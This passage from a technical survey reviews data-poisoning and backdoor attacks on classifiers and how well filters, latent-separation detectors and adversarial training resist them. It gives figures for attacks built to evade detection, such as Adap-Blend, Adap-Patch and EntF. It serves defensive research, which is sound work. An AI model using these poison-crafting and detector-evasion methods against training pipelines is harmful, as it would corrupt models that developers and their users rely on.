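The attacker can also recompute $F$ during the search to exploit the poison's effect on the centres. At this poison rate, recomputing $F$ added only a few percentage points to the error on Enron. It mattered more when Koh and colleagues used ten times as much poison on MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten 1s and 7s. There the attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points with $F$ fixed and by 7.5 with $F$ recomputed.

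Word counts in emails must also be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues let the search use fractions and then rounded them at random, so that 0.3 became 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Rounding preserves the average count but tends to push the poison away from the centre. If the centre is at 0, the squared distance for this word is 0.09 before rounding and 0.3 on average afterwards. They therefore constrained the expected distance after rounding. Without this change, the attack on Enron was a few percentage points weaker. They also repeated each rounded email two or three times to keep the poison in groups.

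### Decoy parameters

The loss filter is harder to predict because its scores come from a model trained on the poisoned data. The attacker needs to know the model to choose the poison, but the model depends on the poison. Koh and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing the model first and then looking for poison that would produce it. They call the chosen model's weights decoy parameters.

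A good decoy makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise adding 3% poison could not make training settle on it. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues took some of the test examples, flipped their labels, added several copies of each to the clean data, and trained a model on the mixture. The flipped examples only help find the decoy and are not the poison. Koh and colleagues obtained 99 candidates for Enron by varying which examples they flipped and how many copies they added. They dropped any candidate that had a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48.

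Training ends when the pulls of all the examples cancel out. For decoy parameters $\theta_d$, clean data $C$ and poison $P$, the condition is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_d;x,y)\;+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_d;\tilde x,\tilde y)\;=\;0,$$

if we leave aside the penalty on large weights that training also includes. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ shows how one example's loss would change with the weights, and the example pulls in the opposite direction. The first sum depends only on the clean data and the decoy, so the attacker can calculate it and then look for poison that cancels it. The total loss here has a single lowest point, so if the two sums cancel, training will end at the decoy.

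Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the clean examples pull one weight down by a total of 60 and the attacker has 30 poisoned points. To reach the decoy, each point has to pull the weight up by 2. If the filter accepts only points that pull by 1.5 or less, the attacker cannot reach it. Koh and colleagues found that aiming at an unreachable decoy still sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

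Once the attacker has a decoy, the loss filter adds the constraint that the decoy must fit every poisoned point well. In a support vector machine, a point's pull, $yx$, does not depend on the size of its loss, as long as the loss is above 0. The attacker can therefore meet this constraint with points that have a low loss and still pull hard.

### What 3% poison did

The earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did much less damage against these filters. Flipping the labels of carefully chosen emails raised the error on Enron by about 2 percentage points, even when the distance filter was the only one. An older version of their min-max attack, which repeatedly adds the accepted point with the highest loss, brought the error to 10.0%. It reached that level only because they gave it the improved rounding, and the loss filter limited the damage.

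The new attacks did far better. The table also includes results for IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence: follows the gradient of the test loss | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT: solves the cancelling condition for a decoy | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
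| Min-max: adds high-loss points that the decoy fits well | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately against the same poison and reported the lowest error, so even a defender who had picked the best filter would have seen errors this high.

Some filters reduced the damage. The distance filter was essential because without it, an attacker can change the model as much as they like by placing a point far enough away. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. The loss filter did the same on Enron against the influence attack, partly because rounding sometimes gave a poisoned email a high loss. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters contributed almost nothing.

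Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, later tested the two best filters together. They ran the three attacks and a newer one on Enron, again with 3% poison. With no filter, the error rose from 2.9% to 34.8%. With the distance and slab filters combined, it rose from 3.2% to 28.8%, so the filters prevented about a fifth of the increase. Suya and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations, including the one above, for generating some invalid poisoned points, but their own figures for Enron are at least as bad for the defender.

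### When stronger regularisation helps the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the distance filter was in place, even though regularisation penalises large weights and so limits how much any single example can change the model. They prepared poison for one strength of regularisation, then varied the defender's setting from a tenth to ten times that strength.

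Their explanation is that a heavily regularised model has less freedom to fit the poison and the clean data at once, so it fits the clean data less well. If the attacks had worked by getting the model to memorise odd examples, stronger regularisation should have weakened them. Weaker regularisation helped somewhat against the influence attack, which then caused less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still caused 22%.

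The loss filter reduced the damage considerably when the defender trained the model in a way the attacker did not expect, although the attacks still worked against the other four filters. Some poison that had a low loss under the expected model had a high loss when the defender changed the regularisation strength, went through the data only once, or used logistic regression instead of a support vector machine. It is less clear how long this protection would last, since Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers could leave themselves a wider margin by aiming for a lower loss.

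### Why some datasets resist

The influence attack did not noticeably raise the error on MNIST-1-7, as the same three researchers had predicted in 2017 with a mathematical guarantee. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, it raised the error from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suspected that the text datasets were easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but left the question open.

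Suya and colleagues measured each dataset along the direction that the clean model uses to tell the classes apart. They compared the gap between the class averages with the spread within each class and with the range in which an attacker can place poison. The table shows their results for support vector machines with 3% poison and no filter. The last column is calculated from their ratios.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in percentage points | Gap relative to spread | Range open to poison |
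|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.3 | About 4 times the gap |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.7 | About 3 times the gap |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.1 | About 20 times the gap |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.2 | About 100 times the gap |

A poisoned email can be more extreme than a poisoned picture of a digit, because pixel brightness has a fixed maximum and word counts don't. The classes in Enron also overlap, so many clean emails lie close to the boundary and a small shift in it misclassifies them. A low clean error doesn't reliably indicate that a dataset is hard to poison. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the attacks still raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

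The same measurements may explain why the filters do so little for Enron. The distance and slab filters cut the range open to poison from about 100 times the gap to about 9 times, which is less room than an attacker has on unfiltered Dogfish. Yet the error on Enron rose by 25.6 percentage points, more than three times the increase on Dogfish. The gap relative to the spread stayed at about 1.2. A filter can restrict where an attacker puts the poison, but it can't separate overlapping classes. Suya and colleagues describe these relationships as correlations and leave a full test of causation to later work, though they found that changing one factor at a time on MNIST-1-7 gradually changed its vulnerability.

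### Limits of the attacks, and of better filters

The attackers relied on the clean training data and the test set, for instance to find decoys. Koh and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about the defender's training method, but not the attacker's data, so their experiments don't show how much damage someone without that data could do. The attackers could also choose the labels of their poison, unlike the spam senders in the dictionary attack. The filters were all automatic, and a person who read the emails might notice the poison, because the attacks produce word counts that may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

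A better filter might not solve the problem. Koh and colleagues considered training a detailed model of clean data and rejecting whatever doesn't match it. They were sceptical, because even a perfect model has to accept every plausible example, and an attacker can add a lopsided selection of them.

They also discuss changing what training minimises. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so one badly fitted point can count as much as many ordinary mistakes, which is how 3% poison can raise the error by 21 percentage points. If training minimised the number of mistakes directly, each poisoned point would count at most once, so an attacker who controlled 3% of the data could add only about 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training examples. But minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard in general, and approximations to it could give attackers new ways to interfere with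 training.

### Filters for deep networks

The decoy method depends on training having a single best outcome. Training a neural network can have many outcomes, so poison designed for one may fail when the defender trains with a different random seed, as the first attempts against ProGNN did.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran the min-max attack with decoys on the full MNIST set of ten digits, with 3% poison and no filter. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points for logistic regression, 0.2 points for a small neural network, and less than 0.1 points for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The attack that had defeated the filters therefore did too little damage to the neural networks to make filtering necessary.

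Lu and colleagues developed a stronger attack that accounts for how the network will respond to retraining. It reduced the accuracy of the two networks by 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network, from 95.0% to 89.4%, though preparing the poison took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. These losses were still small compared with the damage 3% poison did to linear models on Enron.

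Lu and colleagues then tested filters on MNIST. Removing the 3% of examples with the highest loss only reduced the small network's drop in accuracy from 1.50 points to 1.49. Sever, a filter that looks for examples whose gradients stand out along the main direction in which gradients vary, reduced the drop to 1.32 points. Koh and colleagues had singled out Sever in 2018 as a promising method that someone should try to attack. Lu and colleagues trained their attack to start from realistic pictures, but they did not design it around Sever or any other filter. They suggest that breaking Sever might take an extra constraint in the search. Sever's 12% reduction in damage was therefore measured against a fixed attack, and an adaptive attack might remove it.

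A targeted attack on a deep network only has to change the prediction for one chosen picture. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures for the smallest subset that still made the attack work. When the victim trained the whole network from scratch, about 8% of the poisoned pictures were enough. These pictures did not have the highest loss in their class, so a filter that removed the highest-loss examples mostly discarded clean data and left the attack working.

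Many filters for deep networks instead search the network's internal representations, often to find backdoors. Yang and colleagues looked at gradients and found that, early in training, the gradients of effective poisoned images moved away from those of other images in their class and from one another. Their filter, EPIC, repeatedly groups the examples of each class by gradient during training and drops any that end up alone. They report that it greatly reduced the success rate of several published attacks with only a slight loss of accuracy.

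Like the nearest-neighbour filter, EPIC relies on poison being isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that effective poison must be isolated, because each poisoned picture starts from a different clean one and its gradient follows its own path towards the target's gradient. But the attacks they describe pick the starting pictures at random. An attacker who knew about EPIC could start from several nearly identical pictures and try to keep their gradients together. The limit on how far each picture may change might still defeat this attack, but their explanation doesn't rule the attack out.

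## Do backdoor detectors that read a network's representations hold up?

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The picture's latent representation is the last list before the final classification step. In ResNet-20, a small image network, it has 64 numbers. After training, pictures in the same class usually have similar representations.

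Suppose an attacker pastes a small square onto pictures of cats and labels them "dog". The network classifies real dogs by their ears and fur, but it classifies these cats as dogs because of the square. Its representations of the two groups should therefore differ, even though they share a label. If the representations form separate clusters, a defender can find the smaller one, delete those pictures and train again. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this expected separation the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

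Experiments on simple backdoors support it. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a trigger to 200 pictures of one sign in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They relabelled these pictures, about 0.5% of the training set, as another sign, the target class. The trained model then assigned 55% of all triggered pictures to the target class, whatever sign they showed. For triggered pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the figure was almost 99%. The network had learned to recognise the trigger more or less independently of the sign behind it.

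### Four ways to find the second cluster

Spectral Signatures is the method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and takes the representations $R(x_i)$ of all the examples in one class. Let $\hat R$ be their average and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

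The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many examples, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains from scratch.

This works if the poison determines $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the gap between the average clean and average poisoned representation. The gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean examples whenever

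$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and 5% poison, the condition requires a gap of about 11. A gap of that size adds 5.7 to the variance along that line, while natural variation within the groups adds at most 1. With 1% poison, the required gap is over 24. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof still suggests that poison is harder to find when there is less of it.

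Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. In 14 of the 16 runs in their main results, the filter missed at most 10 poisoned pictures. In the worst run it missed 57, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. They concluded that the signature "presents a certain barrier in the design of backdoor attacks".

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that compresses each representation to about ten numbers and splits every class into two clusters. Even a clean class is split in two, so the defender has to check whether one of the clusters is poison. The defender can train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it classifies the excluded examples. The new network mostly classifies real dogs as dogs, but it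 classifies the poison, cats with a square, as cats. Comparing the clusters' sizes is faster, since clean classes split fairly evenly and poison formed a small cluster.

Chen and colleagues detected nearly all the poison in sets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. They argued that, to evade detection, an attacker who supplies only data would have to imitate the target class under whatever training settings the defender chose. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the other method, spectral signatures, to program code.

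SCAn, from Tang and colleagues, treats each representation as the sum of an identity, such as whose face it is, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. It assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, so it can learn that distribution from all the classes. It then tests whether two identities fit each class better than one. SCAn also needs clean data, between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set in their experiments.

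SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement of Spectral Signatures, tries to stop poison from distorting the statistics used to find it. It estimates the spread of the clean examples with a method that a small amount of poison can't change much, then rescales the representations so that the clean examples are spread equally in all directions. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes this as amplifying the spectral signature.

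### Attackers who control training

The first attack designed to hide the clusters did so by changing how the model was trained. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell triggered pictures from clean ones by their representations. They trained the main model to classify well and to make the discriminator fail, by minimising

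$$\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathcal L_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction, $H(x)$ is the representation, and $D$ is the discriminator's guess at $B(x)$, which is 1 for a triggered picture and 0 for a clean one. The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to the disguise.

On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the disguised backdoor still succeeded 97.3% of the time. With Activation Clustering, the success rates were 1.9% and 96.2%.

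Both defence papers assumed an attacker who can't interfere with training, so neither result refutes their claims. The poisoned pictures were ordinary ones with a white square in the corner. A client who received the data along with the model could train a fresh network and would probably find the usual clusters. The attack threatens clients who rely on the representations of a model someone else trained.

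Tang and colleagues tried to make the clusters harder to separate by changing only the data. Their attack, TaCT, adds cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. It mislabels only pictures from one source class, so the network has to use the trigger and the rest of the picture together. With 2% mislabelled pictures and 0.1% cover images, the trigger worked on 97% of pictures from the source class and 12% of the others. Tang and colleagues report that TaCT evaded Activation Clustering, and they built SCAn to catch it. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE also catches TaCT, removing all of its mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10.

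### Hiding the clusters through the data alone

Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks that defeated all four detectors on CIFAR-10. The attacker adds poisoned pictures to the training set, and the victim trains a ResNet-20 on it from scratch. In each attack, 150 pictures, about 0.3% of the training set, carry the trigger and the wrong label. Qi and colleagues call these pictures the payload.

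The attacks also add triggered pictures with correct labels, chosen at random from all the classes, to the training data. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify these pictures. To fit both them and the mislabelled payload, it has to combine the trigger with other details of each picture. The representation of a triggered cat therefore keeps more of the cat's features, and the payload no longer forms a separate cluster.

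The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts faint or partial triggers in the training data and uses a stronger one on the finished model. A network that has learned to respond some of the time to half a trigger responds more reliably to a whole one. The attacker also varies the training triggers from picture to picture, so that the poisoned pictures have less in common.

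Adap-Blend spreads a faint image over the whole picture, and Adap-Patch uses small patches. The table compares them with six earlier attacks when the defender uses SPECTRE. Every attack uses 150 payload pictures. The last column gives the silhouette score, which measures how well the poisoned and clean pictures separate. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining | Silhouette score |
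|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (faint image over the picture) | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| BadNet (small fixed patch) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| ISSBA (trigger differs by picture) | 95.3% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Dynamic (trigger differs by picture) | 97.5% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
| CL (clean-label) | 93.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| TaCT (cover images) | 96.5% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
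| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

A paper that tested SPECTRE only against the first six attacks would have reported over 92% protection. The other three detectors did no better against the adaptive attacks. Spectral Signatures removed 13% of the Adap-Blend payload and 10% of the Adap-Patch payload, and Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none. If anything, Qi and colleagues favoured the defender, because they ran the tests with and without the random flips and crops that are common in training and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

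Adap-Blend needs both its correctly labelled pictures and its modified trigger. Without the correctly labelled pictures, SPECTRE removed 67% of the payload, and the attack's success rate after retraining fell to 9%. With those pictures but an ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time before any defence and 33% after SPECTRE. Qi and colleagues also tried cutting the ordinary Blend attack to 50 poisoned pictures, but SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

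### Failures that needed no adaptation

Some of the older detectors failed on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attack. Activation Clustering removed none of the Blend or ISSBA poison, and SCAn removed none of the Blend poison. Spectral Signatures removed 63% of the TaCT payload, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time after retraining. It removed about the same share of the ISSBA poison, and that attack's success rate fell to 1%. The share of poison removed is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector protects the model, which can only be measured by retraining and testing.

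The low poison rate explains part of this. Chen and colleagues had poisoned at least 10% of the target class, while Qi and colleagues' 150 pictures are under 3% of a CIFAR-10 class. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of Blend pictures to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85% of them and SCAn removed 95%. Activation Clustering still removed none of the ISSBA poison.

SPECTRE had similar trouble on the traffic signs, where it removed all of the BadNet poison but none of the Blend, Dynamic or TaCT poison. It also removed none of the adaptive poison, but this is weak evidence about the effect of adaptation because SPECTRE missed three ordinary attacks too. SCAn had caught all of TaCT on CIFAR-10 but caught none of it on the traffic signs, although the payload there was only 0.3% of the data, compared with 2% in Tang and colleagues' own example.

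Qi and colleagues' setup may explain some of the cases in which SPECTRE removed no poison. SPECTRE picked the class that looked most suspicious and removed pictures only from that class. On CIFAR-10, it removed 225 pictures from a class of about 5,000. Removing that many at random from the right class would have caught about 4% of the poison. SPECTRE removed 0.0% of the Adap-Patch payload, so it was probably cleaning the wrong class. Choosing the right class might not be enough, though. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* tested SPECTRE on an attack against a method for condensing training sets, with the search limited to the poisoned class. SPECTRE worked well in some cases, but on one dataset its accuracy was never above 50%.

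Outside CIFAR-10, the clearest evidence that adaptation matters comes from Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. On that dataset, SPECTRE removed 100% of the poison from two ordinary attacks and 0% from their adaptive versions.

Earlier papers had suggested that the clusters don't always appear. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned pictures don't show the trigger. For most pairs of source and target class, Spectral Signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures, even though the researchers told it which class to search and let it flag 135 of the 800 pictures in that class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that representations also separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

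### What the attacker gives up

The adaptive attacks barely affect clean accuracy, which stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's 92.0%. Their main drawback for the attacker is a weaker backdoor. Without a defence, blending the trigger adaptively lowered its success rate from 89.0% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.1% to 60.8% on Imagenette. Adding more correctly labelled pictures hides the payload better but weakens the backdoor further. With 450 of them, SPECTRE found nothing, and the attack succeeded 56.5% of the time without a defence.

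The attacker also has to get more pictures into the training set. Adap-Blend uses 300 in total (0.6% of the data) and Adap-Patch uses 450 (0.9%). This extra poison doesn't explain why the attacks survive, because SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison when Qi and colleagues gave the ordinary attacks 300 pictures each.

Adding payload pictures helps the attacker only up to a point. With 50 payload pictures, Adap-Blend succeeded just 18% of the time. At around 1,000, the trigger became so frequent that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway, and the detectors began to find the poison again. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the victim's dataset, or how many of the poisoned pictures will end up in it, could easily miss the range that works.

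Another defence, STRIP, can also detect the stronger trigger when the attacker uses it. It blends each input with clean pictures and flags the input if the prediction stays unusually steady. STRIP caught 99% of the inputs with the full Adap-Patch trigger. A fainter version reduced that to 35%, but then the attack worked only 60% of the time.

The attacks also left some difference between poisoned and clean representations. Qi and colleagues showed this by fitting the best straight boundary between the two groups, using knowledge of which samples were poisoned. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, but a better detector might pick up the remaining difference. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove it altogether.

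### Following an input through every layer

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the remaining difference in the earlier layers. At each layer, its detector ranks a set of clean pictures by how close they are to the input and records the rank of the nearest picture from the class the model predicts. For a real dog, that rank is usually first or second in most layers. A triggered cat that the model classifies as a dog starts out among cats, so the nearest dog might rank 30th in an early layer, 12th in a later one and first at the end. The detector flags inputs whose ranks follow an unusual path.

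TED, an earlier version of TED-LaST, compared each input's path through the network with those of clean pictures from every class. Mo and colleagues found that an adaptive attack could evade it by making inputs look normal for some class, not necessarily the predicted one. TED-LaST compares an input only with clean pictures from its predicted class and gives more weight to the layers where that class stands out most clearly.

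On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST's precision (the share of flagged inputs that were actually triggered) was 94.0% against Adap-Blend and 94.8% against Adap-Patch. SCAn's precision in the same test was 0 against both attacks, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' earlier findings. Mo and colleagues also built stronger attacks that combine correctly labelled triggers and partial triggers with a trigger whose target class depends on the picture. TED-LaST's precision stayed above 91% against all of them.

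These figures come from a test in which half of the inputs were triggered. Mo and colleagues' results for Adap-Blend imply that the detector caught about 93% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones. If only one input in a thousand carried a trigger, fewer than 2% of the detector's alarms would be correct. A user would need an easy way to handle the false alarms.

TED-LaST also differs from the other four detectors in that it screens the inputs to a finished model, leaving the poison in the training data and the backdoor in the model. At that stage the attacker has to show the full trigger, which is easier to notice than the weakened triggers in the training set. The defender also needs clean pictures, 200 per class in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign experiments.

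The new attacks may not have been very strong. The CIFAR-10 models that Mo and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 78% to 86%, compared with about 92% in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. More importantly, the attacks combine existing techniques, and Mo and colleagues don't report searching for a trigger that would lower TED-LaST's score. An attacker who had read their paper would target the assumption that a triggered input takes a longer path through the layers than a clean one. Some triggered inputs in their experiments already took fairly short paths, and these were the hardest to detect.

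## Do robust training and model repair hold up?

Filters and detectors only help if they find the poison. A defender can instead leave the poison in the training data and either train in a way that limits its effect or repair the model afterwards.

### Adversarial training against altered pictures

Some indiscriminate attacks slightly change every picture in the training set and keep the labels correct. Filtering can't stop them, because it would have to discard the whole dataset. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on nine versions of CIFAR-10 altered in this way. Its accuracy fell from 94% to between 10% and 24%, and guessing would give 10%. When the pictures were altered with random noise instead, accuracy stayed at 94%.

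Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proposed adversarial training as the cure. If the attacker changed each picture by at most $\epsilon$, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned version. A model that correctly classifies everything within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned picture must therefore get the original right too. Tao and colleagues state this as a theorem:

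$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D).$$

The left-hand side is the average loss of the model $f$ on clean data $D$. The right-hand side is its average loss on the poisoned data $\hat D$ after an opponent has changed every picture by up to $\epsilon$ in the most harmful way. Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. The theorem covers every poison within the limit, including those not yet invented.

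Adversarial training did better against the attacks of the time than the theorem guarantees. According to *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), it could restore accuracy to nearly that of a model trained on clean data. It weakened the poison even when the defender trained with a smaller $\epsilon$ than the attacker used, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

However, the defence can greatly reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reports that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 48%, even when the training data contains no poison.

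### Poison that blurs the classes

The earlier attackers prepared their poison with ordinarily trained models, which rely partly on faint patterns that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such patterns. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) targeted the features that such a network still uses by preparing their poison with an adversarially trained model.

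Their attack, EntF, makes pictures from different classes share features. The attacker first computes the centre of each class in the model's internal representations. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes one version, in which the attacker alters each picture so that its representation moves towards the centre of the nearest other class. In the other version, the attacker moves the representation away from the centre of its own class. A person can still recognise a poisoned picture of a cat, but the network is less able to distinguish it from a picture of a dog.

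An invented example shows why the theorem doesn't prevent this. Suppose the model sees a single feature, which is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and both attacker and defender use $\epsilon=0.6$. The attacker moves the cats to −0.4 and the dogs to +0.4. Adversarial training then has to classify everything from −1.0 to 0.2 as a cat and everything from −0.2 to 1.0 as a dog. These ranges overlap, so no cut-off can separate them, and the lowest possible error on the right-hand side is 50%. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees only that the clean error won't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing. On clean data, the ranges would have been −1.6 to −0.4 and 0.4 to 1.6, which don't overlap.

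On CIFAR-10, with the attack and defence limits both at 8/255, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained model by 13.3 percentage points, as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. Wen and colleagues say this is seven times the drop caused by existing attacks, which implies that those lowered accuracy by about two points. They report that EntF also works against larger defence limits, with partly poisoned datasets and on network designs the attacker hadn't seen.

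Adaptation caused this failure, since the attacks that ignored the defence barely worked. The failure is also only partial: losing 13 points is serious, but the attacks on ordinary training caused losses of 70 to 85 points, so adversarial training still prevents most of the damage.

An attack that works against adversarial training may also be less effective against ordinary training. Zhu, Miao and colleagues class EntF as ineffective against ordinary training, although Wen and colleagues say that it makes the data less useful with or without adversarial training. If EntF does little to an ordinary model, a defender with a trustworthy test set could train one model with adversarial training and one without, then keep the better one. Wen and colleagues anticipate a defence like this and show that a hybrid poison could attack both kinds of training at once.

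The explanation for the attack is less certain than its effect. The evidence that EntF mixes the classes comes from plots that reduce many dimensions to two. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) notes that data can look mixed in such a plot and still be separable by a straight boundary, so the poison may contain simple patterns like those in earlier attacks.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poisoned data reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points lower than training on the original data. But the baseline appears to be ordinary training, in which case the gap includes any accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean data. Measuring the poison's effect alone would require a comparison with a model trained adversarially on the clean images.

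Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) built two further attacks against adversarial training in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*. One changes the prediction for a chosen picture by faintly altering a small share of the training data. The other lowers overall accuracy by putting tiny stickers on the training pictures. A sticker can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, which would take it outside the limit that the theorem assumes.

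### Training that resists targeted poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to defend against targeted attacks and backdoors. During training, the defender simulates a poisoner who alters some of the training pictures to make the model misclassify others, and the model learns to classify both groups correctly. The defender doesn't know the real attacker's target, so the simulation has to use substitute targets. From the start, the model trains on poison designed against its own training procedure.

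EPIC, Yang and colleagues' filter that drops pictures with isolated gradients, aims for similar protection with much less computation. Within each class, it picks the pictures with the most central gradients, assigns every other picture to the nearest of these, and drops any central picture that has no others assigned to it. The number in "EPIC-0.1" is the share of the data picked as central.

Yang and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10 against gradient matching, a clean-label attack that alters training images until their combined gradient resembles the one that would teach the model to mislabel the target. The attacker altered 1% of the training images, and the victim trained the network from scratch.

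| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 minutes |
| Activation Clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 minutes |
| Differentially private training (limits and blurs each example's gradient) | 2% | 70.3% | 16 minutes |
| Training against simulated poison, middle setting | 1% | 90.7% | 122 minutes |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 minutes |
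| EPIC-0.2 | 1.3% | 89.0% | 19 minutes |

These runs went through the data 40 times. In longer runs of 200 passes, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 1% of the time with EPIC-0.2, so a defence that works in a short run needs testing in a longer one. EPIC-0.2 lowered clean accuracy in the long runs from 95.0% to 89.7%, roughly doubling the ordinary error. EPIC also reduced the success rate of the Sleeper Agent backdoor attack from 79% to 12%.

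Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they didn't test EPIC against one. For gradient matching, they mostly used public datasets so that others could reproduce the results. The attack's designers had generated those datasets and could not have taken EPIC into account.

Yang and colleagues discuss an attacker who tries to keep the poisons' gradients together, but they expect that doing so throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also say that starting from similar pictures does not produce clusters. They report no experiment on this, and they recommend further work on how an attacker might choose the starting pictures. EPIC's 1% was measured against fixed attacks, so it is a claimed robustness.

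### Repairing a backdoored model

A customer who receives a finished model may not have the training data, but they can try to remove a backdoor if they have some clean pictures of their own. Pruning deletes the neurons that seem to respond to the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the clean pictures, often with changes meant to remove the backdoor faster. The usual test of a repair is whether the original trigger still works.

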